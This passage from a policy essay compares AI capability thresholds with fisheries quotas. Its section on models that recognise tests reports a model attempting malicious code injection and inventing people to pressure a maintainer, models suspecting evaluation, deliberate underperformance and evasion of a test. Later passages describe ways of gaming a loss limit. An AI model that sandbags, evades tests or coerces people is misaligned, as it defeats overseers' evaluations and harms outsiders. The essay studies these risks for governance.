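The South Pacific review panels reported on fishing objections within 12 weeks. On the invented AI test, scores grow by 5 to 6 points in that time, which is nearly the whole growth allowance, so a developer that objects should follow the rule until the panel decides. The developer should be able to argue that a test was unfair to its model, but not that it deserves a higher limit.

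OpenAI has the option to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. This resembles the northern cod dispute, in which each side could cite the other's fishing to justify its own. A common rule should send such cases to the panel as well.

Admitting newcomers is easier than in fishing, because a new developer that accepts a capability limit doesn't take a share of a quota from existing members. Developers that refuse the limit are a harder problem. Import bans and port controls worked on fishing fleets because the fleets had to land and sell their fish somewhere. Governments have some leverage over AI developers, which need chips, computing power and customers, but a developer can also release a model for anyone to download.

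A halt can make outsiders more dangerous if members keep improving their methods during it. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused advances in training could leak, or that a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. ICCAT had a comparable problem with excess fishing capacity in the Mediterranean, which its members eventually agreed to remove. Larsen and colleagues would likewise limit both training and progress on training methods.

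### Damage that cannot be undone

Serge Garcia argued for moderation in 1994 partly because fish stocks can recover. Even northern cod partly recovered. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. But once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't recall them. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a release among the factors in when developers need to test.

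This difference calls for a stricter trigger, at least for publishing weights. If the developers accepted a 1 percent risk instead of 5 percent, the allowance for measurement error would rise from 10 to 14 points and the trigger would fall to 35. Outsiders can also keep improving a published model for years. If the developers raised the allowance for hidden ability from 5 to 15 points to cover this, the trigger would fall further, to 25. The same reasoning applies to theft, so a model should have strong security well before it reaches the limit.

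### Models that recognize a test

AI models may change their behavior because they are being tested, whereas fish do not change theirs because a survey ship is counting them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, encountered this problem while investigating an incident in its own testing. In July 2026, it gave models a hacking exercise with open internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took nearly all of those actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduced the follow-up study in October.

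*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. However, the newer models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognizing a test. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 percent of runs but stated in 89 percent that its tool results were fabricated, so its behavior is hard to interpret either way.

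Other evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of those in which it did not. Two other models showed a gap in the same direction. But suspicion did not systematically change the outcome, and in one episode a model noted that it was probably in a test and still took the unsafe action.

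These are mostly tests of how models behave, while the invented threshold measures what a model can do. A model that recognizes an ability test would have to underperform on purpose to escape the trigger, and OpenAI has shown that GPT-6 Astra can do so when pushed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes another way ability can spoil a measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web research test it was taking and used the skill being tested to get around it. If this is common, tests will fail most often on the strongest models, which are the ones near the limit.

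Triggers should be stricter if a model can recognize when it is being tested, but a larger margin is only a partial remedy. The ICES buffer protects against errors of a known size, and nobody knows how far a model might lower its score. The better lesson from fisheries is to find a second source of evidence. For northern cod, the falling inshore catch contradicted the misleading trawler data. AI developers could compare test scores with what a model does in ordinary use, and treat a low score as weak evidence of low capability if the model appears to have recognized the test.

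### Short records and no yield model

Fisheries scientists often have decades of data and an accepted model of how a stock grows, whereas AI developers have a few years of data from systems that change within months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) examined figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

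Fast change is a reason to lower the trigger or test more often, and to give every risk judgment an expiry date. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and after the July incident it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". ICES treats some reference points as valid for up to ten years, but for AI even six months would be long.

However, without an accepted model linking capability scores to harm, it is difficult to justify a long and costly halt at a precise score, though extra testing and better security are much easier to defend. A biomass limit often marks the size at which a stock starts to produce fewer young, but a score of 60 has no such meaning until someone connects it to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only 20 percent for defining the risk it will tolerate, partly because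 the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to its own definition of severe harm.

Outsiders also see less of the evidence than they do in fisheries, where scientists from many member states work on a shared assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question, but other experts could at least have debated it.

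Only a few developers lead the AI field, while ICCAT has dozens of members. A small group should find it easier to agree on a common rule and to notice cheating, though this doesn't change where the trigger should be. The Central Arctic halt suggests that these developers should start with abilities that no product yet depends on, because nobody would have to give up existing income.

### Arbitrary numbers, gaming and needless halts

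Critics can fairly call a limit of 60 arbitrary, but so are many fisheries limits, and a rough number can still be useful if everyone knows it in advance. Fisheries bodies, however, can correct their number after seeing whether the stock recovered. If an AI threshold triggers safeguards and no attack follows, nobody can easily tell whether the safeguards worked or were never needed.

Gaming is a more serious objection, and the debate over Pachocki's proposal shows how it might happen. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Even if it were extremely capable, its perplexity would be infinite, so no perplexity limit would restrict it. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

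Developers could also comply honestly with a limit and still defeat its purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that a limit on pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practice tasks and get feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Anthropic's capability scores for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expected companies to shift effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

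The same problem arises in fisheries, where there is a dispute over whether American recreational catches count against the bluefin quota. The remedy there is to count every dead fish. Kaplan's equivalent for AI is to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants at least as much attention given to AI's share of development work and to monitoring as to model performance. Several measures are harder to game than one, provided that any one of them can trigger action. If action required all of them to be triggered, adding measures would weaken the rule.

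The strongest objection is that developers would halt training needlessly, and the invented example supports it. When a model scores 42, there is less than a 2 percent chance that its real ability is already above 60, and an 88 percent chance that it will still be below 60 at the next test. If the developers stopped all training at 39, they would usually stop too early. That could delay useful work in medicine or in defending computer systems, and a rival with weaker safeguards might use the time to catch up.

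For this reason the written response at 39 asks only for more tests and better preparation. Those measures cost far less than a halt, and the tests can reveal a false alarm within weeks. The developers would stop training only on stronger evidence. They would still sometimes stop training a harmless model, just as a cautious catch limit sometimes leaves fish in the sea that a fleet could safely have taken. But the fleet can usually catch those fish in a later year, while a company that loses its lead may not regain it. Developers therefore have more reason than fishing states to insist that their main competitors accept the same rule.
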